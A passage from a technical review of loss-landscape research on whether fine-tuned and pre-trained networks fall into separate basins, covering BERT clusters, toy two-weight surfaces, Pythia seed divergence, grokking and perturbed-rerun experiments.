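When Juneja and colleagues replaced the convexity gap with the straight-line distance between weights, the clusters were still very clear and predicted behaviour. They consider an extreme explanation in which all the models lie around the edge of one round hill, and the convexity gap between any two depends only on the distance between them. The ring is such a surface, because two models on it at distance d have a barrier and a convexity gap that both equal d⁴/16.

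Their reply is that the relation between distance and gap differs within and between clusters. Distance rises more steeply with the gap for pairs in the same cluster. But the ring has that property too, because the single curve d⁴/16 looks different at its two ends:

| Two models on the ring | Distance | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees apart | 0.26 | 0.0003 |
| 30 degrees apart | 0.52 | 0.0045 |
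| 90 degrees apart | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 150 degrees apart | 1.93 | 0.87 |

Distance rises by about 61 for each unit of gap between the first two rows, and by about 0.8 between the last two. Separate straight lines fitted to the close pairs and the distant pairs would therefore have different slopes, even though one formula covers all the pairs. So the comparison doesn't rule out the round hill. Convexity gaps and distances together aren't enough to distinguish a wall between two basins from a bend in one connected region, though this doesn't show that the BERT surface is a ring.

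The clusters also depend on the pre-trained model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer and with a slightly different objective. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI did better on the lexical-overlap test and formed no clear clusters. But the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models, so large barriers can exist without clear clusters.

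Training the classification head first, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network has an even stronger effect. On MNLI, this greatly reduced the convexity gaps and left only a slight outlier in place of the clusters. Juneja and colleagues note that training a linear head on a frozen network is a convex problem, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from about the same place.

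The training loss is the same function of the weights under both procedures. If it has two hollows, both remain when the head is trained first, but the runs no longer reach the second one. That would fit basins of attraction, where the endpoint of a run depends on where it starts. It would fit the ring equally well, since runs that start at the same angle end at the same angle.

For MNLI, the data support two linear basins without a sharp boundary between them. Barriers are low within groups and high between them, which is good evidence for this, although spectral clustering doesn't guarantee a small gap for every pair in a cluster. The curved path counts against separate low-loss components, at least for the pair tested. It is still unclear whether the clusters are separate basins of attraction. The seeds affected where runs ended, but on MNLI and QQP each seed changed both the head and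 the data order, and nobody tried the same head with a new order or pushed a half-trained model towards the other cluster.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication is a Stanford student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, in which Thaman fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on a tenth of QQP and of MNLI, with two seeds per model. The convexity gap between the seeds shrank during fine-tuning, and it shrank more for RoBERTa than for BERT. Thaman also reports an "improved" gap, defined as the largest convexity gap on any part of the line. The convexity gap is already a maximum over all parts of the line, so the two gaps should be equal. But the reported changes in them differ, for example 0.49 and 0.39 for BERT on MNLI. Something is therefore wrong in the calculation, and the numbers deserve little weight.

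Two seeds are too few to find a minority cluster. If 12 of 100 models belong to it, a randomly chosen pair falls in different clusters only 21% of the time. With a split like the one on CoLA, the figure is 4%.

The same limit applies to *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which compares two seeds of each of two fine-tuning recipes, at 11 points per line. Accuracy dipped by 0.7 percentage points for one pair (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5), and there was no clear dip for the other. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 369 lines across 18 models. Each line joins solutions trained from different seeds for the same behaviour, such as answering in French. Even at its weakest point on the line, the behaviour was typically as strong as at the ends. This is good evidence that many learned behaviours survive averaging. However, the test measures how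 well a model follows the behaviour rather than its loss, and it covers behaviours the models were trained to show, whereas the BERT clusters differed on questions that their training data didn't settle.

### What the result implies about path dependence

Training is path-dependent if incidental details, such as the random seed, change how the finished model behaves. Writers on AI safety forums took up the BERT result because path dependence would affect how well people can predict a model's behaviour from its training setup, or steer it by intervening early. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger split the idea into claims that could each hold without the others: runs may vary, the variation may fall into distinct clusters, the clusters may be stable during training, and the finished model may be predictable from a half-trained one.

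The BERT experiment gives strong evidence for the first. The MNLI models differed only in their seeds, yet their accuracy on the lexical-overlap test varied widely. Such variation doesn't require basins, since on the ring the starting angle completely determines the outcome without any barrier. Image models can vary in the same way. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five fine-tuning runs each for several versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with only the data order varied. In one setup, two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three tests with unfamiliar images, and in another setup one run did. Nobody measured barriers between these runs, and five runs are too few to establish clusters.

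The forum writers disagreed about how far this extends to larger models. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* presents, as intuition, the view that path dependence is low to moderate in pre-training and probably higher when fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning. A commenter there cited the BERT paper and asked whether its basins would persist as models grow. In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one reader was willing to bet that most current architectures show almost no path dependence, and another argued that path dependence must vary between training processes.

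Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, offered a more specific hypothesis. BERT's pre-training stopped well before the model had converged, while RoBERTa's went on much longer. Kirk argued that longer pre-training makes one set of features stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses them and ends in the same basin. Large language models are trained on most of their data only once and in that respect are more like BERT, so fine-tuning them should be path-dependent.

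*Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives some support for this. It pre-trained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned copies from successive checkpoints. Copies from later checkpoints were better connected, and after 6,250 steps of pre-training, performance no longer dropped along the path between them. But Kirk's comparison of BERT with RoBERTa is weaker evidence than it looks, because RoBERTa lacked the clusters but had barriers of similar size, and it differs from BERT in more than the length of pre-training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found, in tests of BERT and OLMo, that more pre-training doesn't necessarily make fine-tuning more stable.

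Another dispute was over what a loss barrier on the straight line between two models shows. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) argues that if two models are not linearly connected, they rely on different mechanisms, meaning that their predictions are insensitive to different changes in the input. *The Butterfly Effect* reports a related pattern in fine-tuned BERT: models separated by higher barriers also differ more in their internal representations. The objection is that training doesn't move in straight lines, so a run might still get from one model to the other despite a barrier on the line between them. The curved path between the MNLI models gives this objection some support. Linear barriers can be a useful sign that two models work differently, even if they are weak evidence about where training can go.

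Hebbar and Hubinger's account of stable clusters suggests a more direct test: pushing a model towards the other cluster during training, then letting training continue. If the clusters are stable, the effect of a small push should die away, while a large enough push should move the model permanently to the other cluster, with almost no intermediate outcomes. On the ring, by contrast, the effect of a push of any size along the circle would persist.

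## Why finished models cannot settle the question, and what recorded training runs add

Juneja and colleagues' measurements of their finished BERT models were consistent with both two separate basins and one curved region. Training more models in the same way would not have settled which was right, because very different loss surfaces can produce the same finished models.

### Three surfaces that produce the same two clusters

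Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. Half the runs start with u within 0.05 of −2, the other half with u within 0.05 of +2, and v starts anywhere between −1 and 1. Every run takes 10,000 steps of gradient descent with learning rate 0.1. Three losses give nearly the same result:

- Two wells: L = v² + (u²/4 − 1)²
- Flat valley: L = v²
- Slow valley: L = v² + 0.00005u²

The two wells are the double well from earlier, stretched so that the minima lie at u = −2 and u = +2, with a second weight, v, added. On all three surfaces each step cuts v by a fifth, so v is practically zero after 50 steps. In the two wells, u slides to −2 or +2. In the flat valley the loss does not depend on u, so each run keeps its starting u. In the slow valley the slope along u is 0.0001u, so each step multiplies u by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.99999. After 10,000 steps u is still about 90% of its starting value, so a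 run that starts at u = 2 ends at about 1.81.

All three experiments end with two tight clusters, one on each side of u = 0, but the number of basins of attraction differs. The slow valley has only one, because every run would reach u = 0 if it continued for about a million steps. In the flat valley, every value of u is the endpoint of its own thin basin, the line of starts that share that u. (If the final set A is the whole valley floor, there is a single basin.)

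| | Two wells | Flat valley | Slow valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basins of attraction | 2 | One for each value of u | 1 |
| Final u | −2 and +2 | Near −2 and +2 | Near −1.81 and +1.81 |
| Barrier between the clusters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoints of a run that starts at u = 2.05 | 2.00 within 20 steps, then constant | 2.05 throughout | 2.03 after 1,000 steps, 1.85 after 10,000 |
| What remains of a push of 0.5 along u after 10,000 more steps | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.45 |

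The final weights alone don't separate the three cases. Measuring the loss along the line between the clusters identifies the case with two wells, but doesn't distinguish between the valleys. In the slow valley, the loss at u = 1.81 is only 0.00016 higher than at u = 0, a difference too small to detect given the sampling error of most measured losses.

Checkpoints can distinguish the two valleys if the drift is larger than the noise. In the slow valley, u moves by about 0.02 between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. If minibatch noise shifts each saved value by 0.1, the drift is not visible between neighbouring checkpoints, only as a trend over the whole run. Pushing the model along u can also distinguish the valleys, but it takes more than 1,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, 0.495 of the 0.5 push remains, so the slow valley still looks flat.

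Real networks have directions like these. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from ten trained networks and walks away from each one along directions in which the loss has almost no curvature. In weight space, the solutions on these walks cluster by starting network. When compared by their internal representations, the ten trained networks nearly coincide, and the solutions on the walks spread far beyond them.

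The slow valley is just as ordinary, since it is the flat valley with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay of strength 0.0001 adds 0.00005 times the square of each weight to the loss. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, train ResNet50 with exactly this strength and an initial learning rate of 0.1. (Their recipe also has momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and would make the drift about ten times faster.)

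### When a model stays put

A model may stay in its cluster only because the schedule lowers the learning rate, as the BERT script does. Suppose the learning rate in the slow valley falls to a tenth of its value every 10,000 steps. Then u drops from 2 to 1.81 in the first 10,000 steps, and would get no lower than 1.79 however long training continued. The checkpoints would show u settling, much as in the two wells. Under this schedule the slow valley no longer has a single basin, because each starting value of u leads to its own endpoint.

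Singh and colleagues may have recorded something similar. They compared ResNet50's weights after each of 90 epochs and found that the angle between the current and starting weights stopped changing much at around epoch 30. Later updates were small and often pointed partly backwards. But their schedule also cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 30, so the direction of the weights may have settled by then, or the steps may simply have become smaller. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 past epoch 30 would help distinguish these explanations.

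A lower learning rate also weakens the minibatch noise that could carry a run over a barrier. Physicists describe the strength of such random motion as a temperature. In the picture that *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives, a particle on a hilly surface explores widely at high temperature and stays in one hollow for much longer at low temperature. The relation between learning rate and escape time described earlier then becomes

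τ = τ₀ · e^(ΔE/T),

where T, the temperature, rises in proportion to the learning rate, ΔE is the effective height of the barrier and τ₀ is a base time. Halving the learning rate halves T, which squares the exponential factor. A run that would have escaped after 100 times the base time now needs 10,000 times.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls a state metastable if it holds trajectories for a very long time without being an attractor. Ersoy and Wiesner, in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately produce such states in a multilayer linear network with 170 weights. From random starting weights, the network learned the task's two features in about 10 epochs. They then started runs from checkpoints that a stronger penalty on large weights had confined to poorer solutions. A run that started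 with one feature took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. A run that started with neither took over 7,000 epochs to learn the first and over 10,000 to learn both.

Stopping these runs at epoch 5,000 would have left three groups of models separated by loss barriers. The groups would lie in separate basins of attraction under gradient descent without noise, but under SGD the runs in two of the groups later moved to the third.

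A training run can also stall where there is no barrier. Near a saddle, where the loss slopes down in some directions and up in others, the gradient is almost zero. Farid describes how training slows there for a long time and then moves on quickly. So a plateau in the loss doesn't show whether the run had to cross a barrier.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested how long a difference between two runs can last. Pairs of small image classifiers started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu scored how much their internal representations differed, with 0 for a perfect match. Across five pairs, the average score was 0.15 after 10,000 shared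 updates and 0.19 after 50,000. By then the two networks in a pair differed by only 0.18 percentage points in accuracy, though they still disagreed on about 3% of images.

Separate basins could explain this, but so could flat directions. Mutlu used no weight decay, so nothing pulled the weights along directions that don't affect the loss. The networks also used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero on every training image gets no gradient, so its weights keep the values they already had. When Mutlu switched to LeakyReLU units, which always pass some gradient, the score at 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115 in a comparison at matched learning rates. It fell in all five pairs, but that is too few for statistical significance (p = 0.097). Mutlu also doesn't assume that what persists for 50,000 updates is permanent.

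### Seeds that separate and come back together

The best public records of training come from the Pythia models. Each pre-training run lasts 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and extra ones near the start. The smaller sizes have ten runs with different seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of these seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each checkpoint they computed the average KL divergence between the seeds' predictions for the next token. They found four phases:

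| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use the context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | Making better use of long contexts |

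The loss fell throughout, so the loss curve does not show that the seeds first converged, then separated, and then (in the larger models) slowly converged again. The seeds separated in the first 1.4% of training, which the public checkpoints of the BERT runs do not cover. Fehlauer and colleagues had the same problem with another BERT collection, which has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so they could see only the last two phases.

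For the larger models, the gap at step 2,000 was temporary, so a cluster found then would have been a poor guide to where the runs ended up. For the smallest models the gap remained, which would happen in either separate basins or a flat valley. The gap also depended on the kind of word. The seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than they had started. These are averages over pairs of seeds, so they show how far apart the seeds are but not whether they form groups. Fehlauer and colleagues add that the learning rate was still rising during most of the early phases, which may have affected when the seeds separated.

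*Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tracked Pythia checkpoints in weight space and in the space of log-likelihood vectors described earlier. In both spaces, the squared distance from a reference checkpoint grew roughly as nᶜ, where n is the number of further training steps. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, c was about 1 for the weights and about 0.2 for the log-likelihoods, so taking ten times as many steps increased the squared distance tenfold in weight space but only about 1.6-fold in log-likelihood space. The models' behaviour had nearly settled while their weights kept changing.

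A random walk gives a value of 1. In a bowl, the slope would pull the weights back and the squared distance would level off, so the record suggests that the weights were drifting along flat directions. But a weak pull would look the same over such a short stretch. In the slow valley with noise added, the pull takes around 100,000 steps to have a noticeable effect. The stretch also contains only about ten checkpoints, and Kishino and colleagues warn that more frequent ones might give different exponents.

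Records can also explain a cluster. Among the 410-million-weight models, those with seeds 3 and 4 ended much further from the others than the others were from one another. Someone with only the finished models might have called these two a second basin. The training record shows that both runs had loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss. The spikes explain the separation but don't show whether the basins differ, because a spike could have thrown the runs into another basin or merely set them back. (Seed 3 is also one of the five that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so their average at this size includes an unusual run.) Records can be faulty, though. Kishino and colleagues left out one checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight model because its weights were so far from those before and after it that they suspected a saving error.

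Runs can resemble one another through almost all of training without sharing a loss surface. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models of three architectures: a transformer, Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. They used six seeds per architecture, and models with the same seed saw the same text at the same steps. They saved 73 checkpoints per run over 4,000 steps and compared the log-probabilities that the models gave to tens of thousands of words in context. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, both between seeds and between architectures.

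All the models also went through the same stages. Their predictions first followed how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, then longer and longer sequences. Pooling checkpoints of different ages from such runs could therefore produce clusters that correspond to stages of training rather than loss basins.

The high correlations are compatible with the sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found between steps 256 and 2,000, because correlation and KL divergence measure different things. If one model's log-probabilities are all twice another's, the two correlate perfectly, yet the models assign very different probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues chose the KL divergence partly for this reason. The same recorded outputs can therefore make runs look similar or different, depending on the measure.

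### Looking for basins in a record of many runs

Agudelo, Guigue and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks*, turn whole sets of runs into a graph. For a classifier, the method works as follows:

1. At each recorded step of each run, list the classes the model predicts for all the training examples.
2. Measure the distance between two lists as the fraction of examples on which they differ.
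3. Merge the lists into clusters, as long as no two lists in a cluster differ by more than a threshold τ.
4. Draw each cluster as a node, and draw an arrow between two nodes whenever a run moves from one to the other.

The method works for any learning algorithm that makes predictions step by step. Agudelo and colleagues first applied it to small neural networks and two other kinds of algorithm, with 30 runs each. The neural network runs typically began at separate nodes, soon merged into a common route and ended in one node or a tight group of nodes. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that there was nothing general to learn, and the runs then mostly kept to separate routes. On handwritten digits, a measure of how easily one node can be reached from another fell from 0.29 to 0.03. The graphs therefore reflect a real difference in how training proceeds,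 although shuffling the labels also changes the loss surface.

The paper calls a group of closely linked end nodes a basin of attraction. Its graphs support part of this description. Runs move back and forth between the nodes of such a group, sometimes to a worse fit, so no single node traps them. Seeing a run move from one cluster to another is good evidence that the first doesn't hold its models permanently, but seeing no such moves is much weaker evidence that it does, since no run crosses between the clusters in the slow valley either.

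For one dataset, on the energy efficiency of buildings, the neural network runs ended at two nodes on separate branches, which Agudelo and colleagues hypothesise are two distinct basins. The number of nodes depends on τ, which they set by hand to make the graphs readable. If two groups of models differ on at most 5% of the examples, they form two nodes when τ is 4% but can merge into one when τ is 6%. The method also sorts this dataset's numerical answers into ten bins before comparing them, so nearly equal predictions can land in different bins. Repeating the analysis with other thresholds and bins would show whether the two branches are robust, but only further training could show whether they are basins.

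A good enough record might still show when a run enters its basin. Yunis (2026) looked for this moment in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, using experiments first published in 2022. Yunis trained groups of runs that shared their early steps and then continued separately, and measured the loss at random weighted averages of the finished models. (The set of all such averages is the models' convex hull.) If the runs separated late enough, the averages nearly always had a lower training loss than the models. The point after which this held was early in training, often before the loss had fallen by half.

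If runs enter a bowl-shaped region at that point, the loss surface around them might become more bowl-shaped there. Yunis tracked two signs of this through training: how strongly the loss curves downwards in some directions, and whether it bulges upwards on the line between two possible next steps. Neither changed noticeably at that point. Yunis concludes that runs seem to settle into different convex hulls "much more gradually" than a single moment of divergence would suggest. This conclusion rests on finding no signal in two local measures, and another measure might still reveal one. For now, there is no known sign in the local shape of the loss that a single run's destination is fixed.

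### A second algorithm under the first

Some writers cite grokking as a different reason to object to the whole picture of basins. A network groks when it fits its training data early but generalises to new inputs only after much more training. The standard example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorises the sums it has seen and gets the others wrong. Much later, its accuracy on unseen sums rises sharply.

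*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) shows that a network can change a great deal between memorising and generalising, rather than sitting in a memorising basin until it happens on a generalising one. The paper's main network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, both training and test loss stayed flat. But over the same period, the training loss measured without the general method's contribution to the output rose steadily, so the network was relying on that method more and more. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

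*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on an AI safety forum, bases the objection on this result. While the network appears to descend into a memorising basin, a second algorithm is also forming that hardly affects the output yet. The visible shape of the loss therefore reflects whichever algorithm matters most at the time. The post suggests picturing two basins added together, with gradient descent going down both at once. In the slow valley, likewise, the rapid fall in v² accounts for nearly all the change in the loss, while u moves slowly towards zero and barely changes it.

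In the comments, one reader replied that a network can't be in two basins at once. The reader defines a basin as a region in which every point implements the same algorithm, with the same internal steps. Under this definition, a network that adds even a small piece of circuitry moves to a new basin, and a grokking network passes through dozens.

Much of this dispute is about what "basin" means. The reader's definition concerns a network's inner workings, so applying it requires knowing the algorithm. Under the definition of a basin of attraction, a network at epoch 5,000 is already in the basin of the generalising solutions, because continued training takes it there, even though it still behaves like a memoriser. The objection does hold against the common practice of inferring a model's eventual algorithm from its present loss and behaviour.

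Grokking can also produce false clusters. Yunis, who repeated the clock-addition experiment, plotted a single seed because different seeds generalise at different times. If someone trained a hundred seeds and stopped them all at an epoch when only some had generalised, the models would form two groups with almost the same training loss but very different accuracy on unseen sums. With more training, both groups could reach the same kind of solution.

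Researchers disagree about whether a barrier or slow drift keeps a grokking network on its plateau. *Noise-Driven Escape* attributes the delay to a barrier that random noise must overcome. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compared the two explanations in its own grokking experiment by varying the weight decay and recording how long the plateau lasted. A formula for noise-driven escape fitted badly, predicting times too short by a factor of about 1.7 at a weight decay of 0.1, and the paper concludes that slow drift ended the plateau. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) also favours drift. It argues that once the network has memorised its data, weight decay moves it gradually along the slow valley of zero-loss solutions towards smaller weights. The experiments use different networks and tasks, so both explanations may be right in their own settings.

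It is unclear whether large language models build hidden algorithms in this way. The forum post leaves the question open because grokking networks have far more weights than their tiny datasets require, while large language models train on vast amounts of text. Finding out would require saved weights, because a log of losses can miss the change entirely. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) makes this point for clock addition, where a nearly flat training loss doesn't show whether the network's internal features are still changing. Saved weights also allow tests that nobody had thought of during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first, then go back to earlier checkpoints to measure how much of it was already there.

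## Rerunning training from perturbed states

Researchers copy a saved training state, change the copy slightly, finish training both and compare the results. This shows where the run would have gone from a slightly different state, which a record of the original run cannot show. If the two runs end in different final sets, a boundary between basins of attraction lies somewhere between the two states.

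The double well illustrates this test when the boundary between basins is perfectly sharp. Gradient descent with learning rate 0.05, started at w = 0.01, just to the right of the hilltop, goes to +1, but a push of 0.02 to the left at the start sends it to −1. After 10 steps the weight has reached 0.06, so a leftward push must exceed 0.06 to change the outcome. That threshold rises to 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.96 after 30. The run becomes harder to divert simply because it moves away from the boundary.

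### Branching with fresh noise

Later studies mostly follow a design that Frankle and colleagues used on image classifiers in 2019. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and random changes to the images. They called the network stable at step k if the finished copies were linearly connected.

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training |
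|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start of training, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. The table shows test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any step tested.

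Copies that separate late might be connected only because they had little time left to drift apart. To check this, Frankle and colleagues copied ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at step k, reset the learning-rate schedule, and trained the copies for the full number of steps. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones, so connectivity in these networks depends on the state at step k rather than the remaining training time.

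Even so, a straight line without a barrier doesn't guarantee a single basin of attraction. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the design with groups of ResNet-20 copies and again finds late branches linearly connected. But it argues that noise can confine a run even where the loss is flat, if the loss surface curves more sharply further along the path. In a variant of the flat valley, for example, L = k(u) · v², where k is 1 at u = ±2 and rises to 5 at u = 0. The loss is zero along the floor, v = 0, so there is no barrier. But minibatch noise keeps v slightly away from zero, and the slope along u then pushes the run towards the nearer end, where k is smaller. In the paper's measurements on a larger ResNet, such curvature barriers became relatively more important late in training.

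Fresh noise also changes every later step, so it can't show how small a difference can send a run elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this type of comparison the forked-run experiment. The experiment works equally well with a single controlled change.

### One small change, then identical training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran that version in five steps:

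1. Choose a starting state, either random or pre-trained.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Make two copies and add noise of size σ to one of them.
4. Finish training both copies with the same batches in the same order, the same changes to the images and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Compare the finished networks.

They checked that the two copies finish exactly identical when no noise is added. Equal accuracy would not have been enough to show this, because two runs that have diverged can still round to the same score, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out. That paper requires a repeated run to match bit for bit in its weights, optimiser state and raw outputs.

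The perturbation size σ is relative to the network's initial weights, so σ = 0.01 is a change of about 1%. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights in the direction of either random noise or the gradient of one random minibatch. The gradient perturbation amounts to one extra training step of adjustable length. They compared the finished networks by the straight-line distance between their weights, the barrier in training loss, the barrier after weight matching, and the similarity of their internal representations. They measured that similarity with angular CKA, which is 0 degrees when the representations match perfectly and 90 degrees when they have nothing in common.

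Kwok and colleagues use "loss basin" to mean a linearly connected region of low loss. A barrier between two networks proves that they aren't in the same convex region. The paper also assumes the converse, stating in a footnote that networks with no barrier count as sharing a basin. This assumption fails for the loss curve with two dips from the BERT section, because the ordinary barrier measure misses the hill between the dips.

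### How quickly the sensitivity fades

In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Perturbing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their initial size was enough to leave a large barrier between the trained copies. They then applied noise of that strength to fewer and fewer weights, and changing one weight out of about a million still left a large barrier. That change is much smaller than the differences GPUs introduce when they aren't set to run deterministically.

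The same changes made after 0.5% of training, or 125 steps, produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only changes of 10% of the initial size produced a barrier. Smaller steps or too little remaining training can't explain the early drop, because at step 125 the learning rate was still rising and nearly all of training lay ahead.

Weight matching did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues infer that the copies compute different functions rather than the same function with the neurons reordered, though they accept that a better alignment might exist. Copies with higher barriers also had more dissimilar representations, as measured by angular CKA, which supports their inference.

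The double well predicts that runs become harder to divert, but it doesn't explain why they are so easy to divert at the start. With one boundary, a push of 0.0001 can divert only starts within 0.0001 of it, and a random start would almost never be that close. In the ResNet, tiny changes diverted training reliably. One explanation is that boundaries pass close to almost every starting point. Another is that training amplifies small differences and spreads the copies over a continuous range of solutions. Two copies could then be like distant points on the ring, with a barrier on the straight line between them but no boundary separating them. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations because they compare each copy with its original and don't sort many copies into groups.

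Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, as small differences would in a simple chaotic system. The size of the initial change also had little effect on the growth curves.

A longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises) and a wider, shallower network both made training less sensitive to perturbations, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the main text associates larger batches with more stability and weight decay with less stability, while the appendix states the opposite on both.

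### Starting from a pre-trained model

Pre-training can remove the barriers without making the weights any less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has pictures in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and changed one copy at the first step:

| Change, relative to initial weights | Final distance between the copies | Barrier in training loss |
|---|---|---|
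| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the initial change a thousand times larger increased the final distance by only about 2.5%. The outcome is highly sensitive to tiny changes when measured by distance, but completely stable when measured by the barrier. Fine-tuning in the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, left the copies about 70 apart with barriers of at most 0.01. Much larger changes, of 10% of the initial size, produced barriers in both directions.

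For language models, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a re-creation of BERT with public checkpoints, on five language tasks, starting from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two tasks, QNLI and RTE, the barriers were highest for the fully pre-trained checkpoint. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with 1 billion weights, on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints also led to higher barriers in OLMo.

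Kwok and colleagues suggest that MultiBERT may have overfitted its pre-training data, and point out that the last checkpoint was less accurate on these tasks before fine-tuning. This is weak support, because the accuracies before fine-tuning were close to chance on QNLI, a yes-or-no task, where the three checkpoints scored 54%, 52% and 44%. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint scored highest, at 91%.

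Barriers also varied among four Vision Transformers, so the difference isn't simply between vision and language. The one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had the highest barriers, about ten times those of a model of the same size without that extra round. All these fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Distance and barrier height rose together for ResNet-20 but were almost unrelated for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI or CoLA. None of the tests used MNLI or QQP, where Juneja and colleagues had found their main clusters, so it is still unknown whether a perturbation can move a model from one of those clusters to the other.

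### Branches of language-model pre-training

A training run can also branch because of its data. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch. They did this for eight seeds with three different inserted passages, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

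The finished models were up to 44.1% as far from their twins in their weights as models from different seeds were from one another. But the barrier between twins, measured on held-out text, was at most 3.0% of the barrier between seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the change moved the model within its basin.

Comparing this barrier with the one between seeds may make it look smaller. Speck and Shepard note that networks from different seeds have their neurons in different orders, which inflates the distance between them, and this mismatch also inflates the barrier. In Theus and colleagues' small GPT-2 models, alignment cut the barrier between seeds from 4.35 to 0.41. A similar cut here would raise this barrier from 3.0% to about 32% of the barrier between seeds. The experiment shows that one changed sequence matters far less than a new seed, but whether the barrier is low enough to count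 as a single linear basin depends on the tolerance chosen.

Predictions can stay sensitive to small weight changes until much later in training than loss barriers suggest. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They copied it at step 2,000, applied a change of size 0.00001 to one copy's weights, and trained both copies on the same batches. After 200 more steps, the copies disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7% of the time, although their losses were nearly equal. When measured 1,000 steps after the change, disagreement was about 27% for changes made at step 2,000 and at most 1.5% for changes made at step 4,000.

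Sensitivity did not fall steadily during training. Among the checkpoints Liu and colleagues sampled, the sensitivity score peaked at step 2,000 for one seed, 1,500 for another and 3,500 for a third. Much of this pattern may come from the learning rate. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far apart the copies' updates ended up. Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers, so the copies may have remained linearly connected while disagreeing on a third of their predictions.

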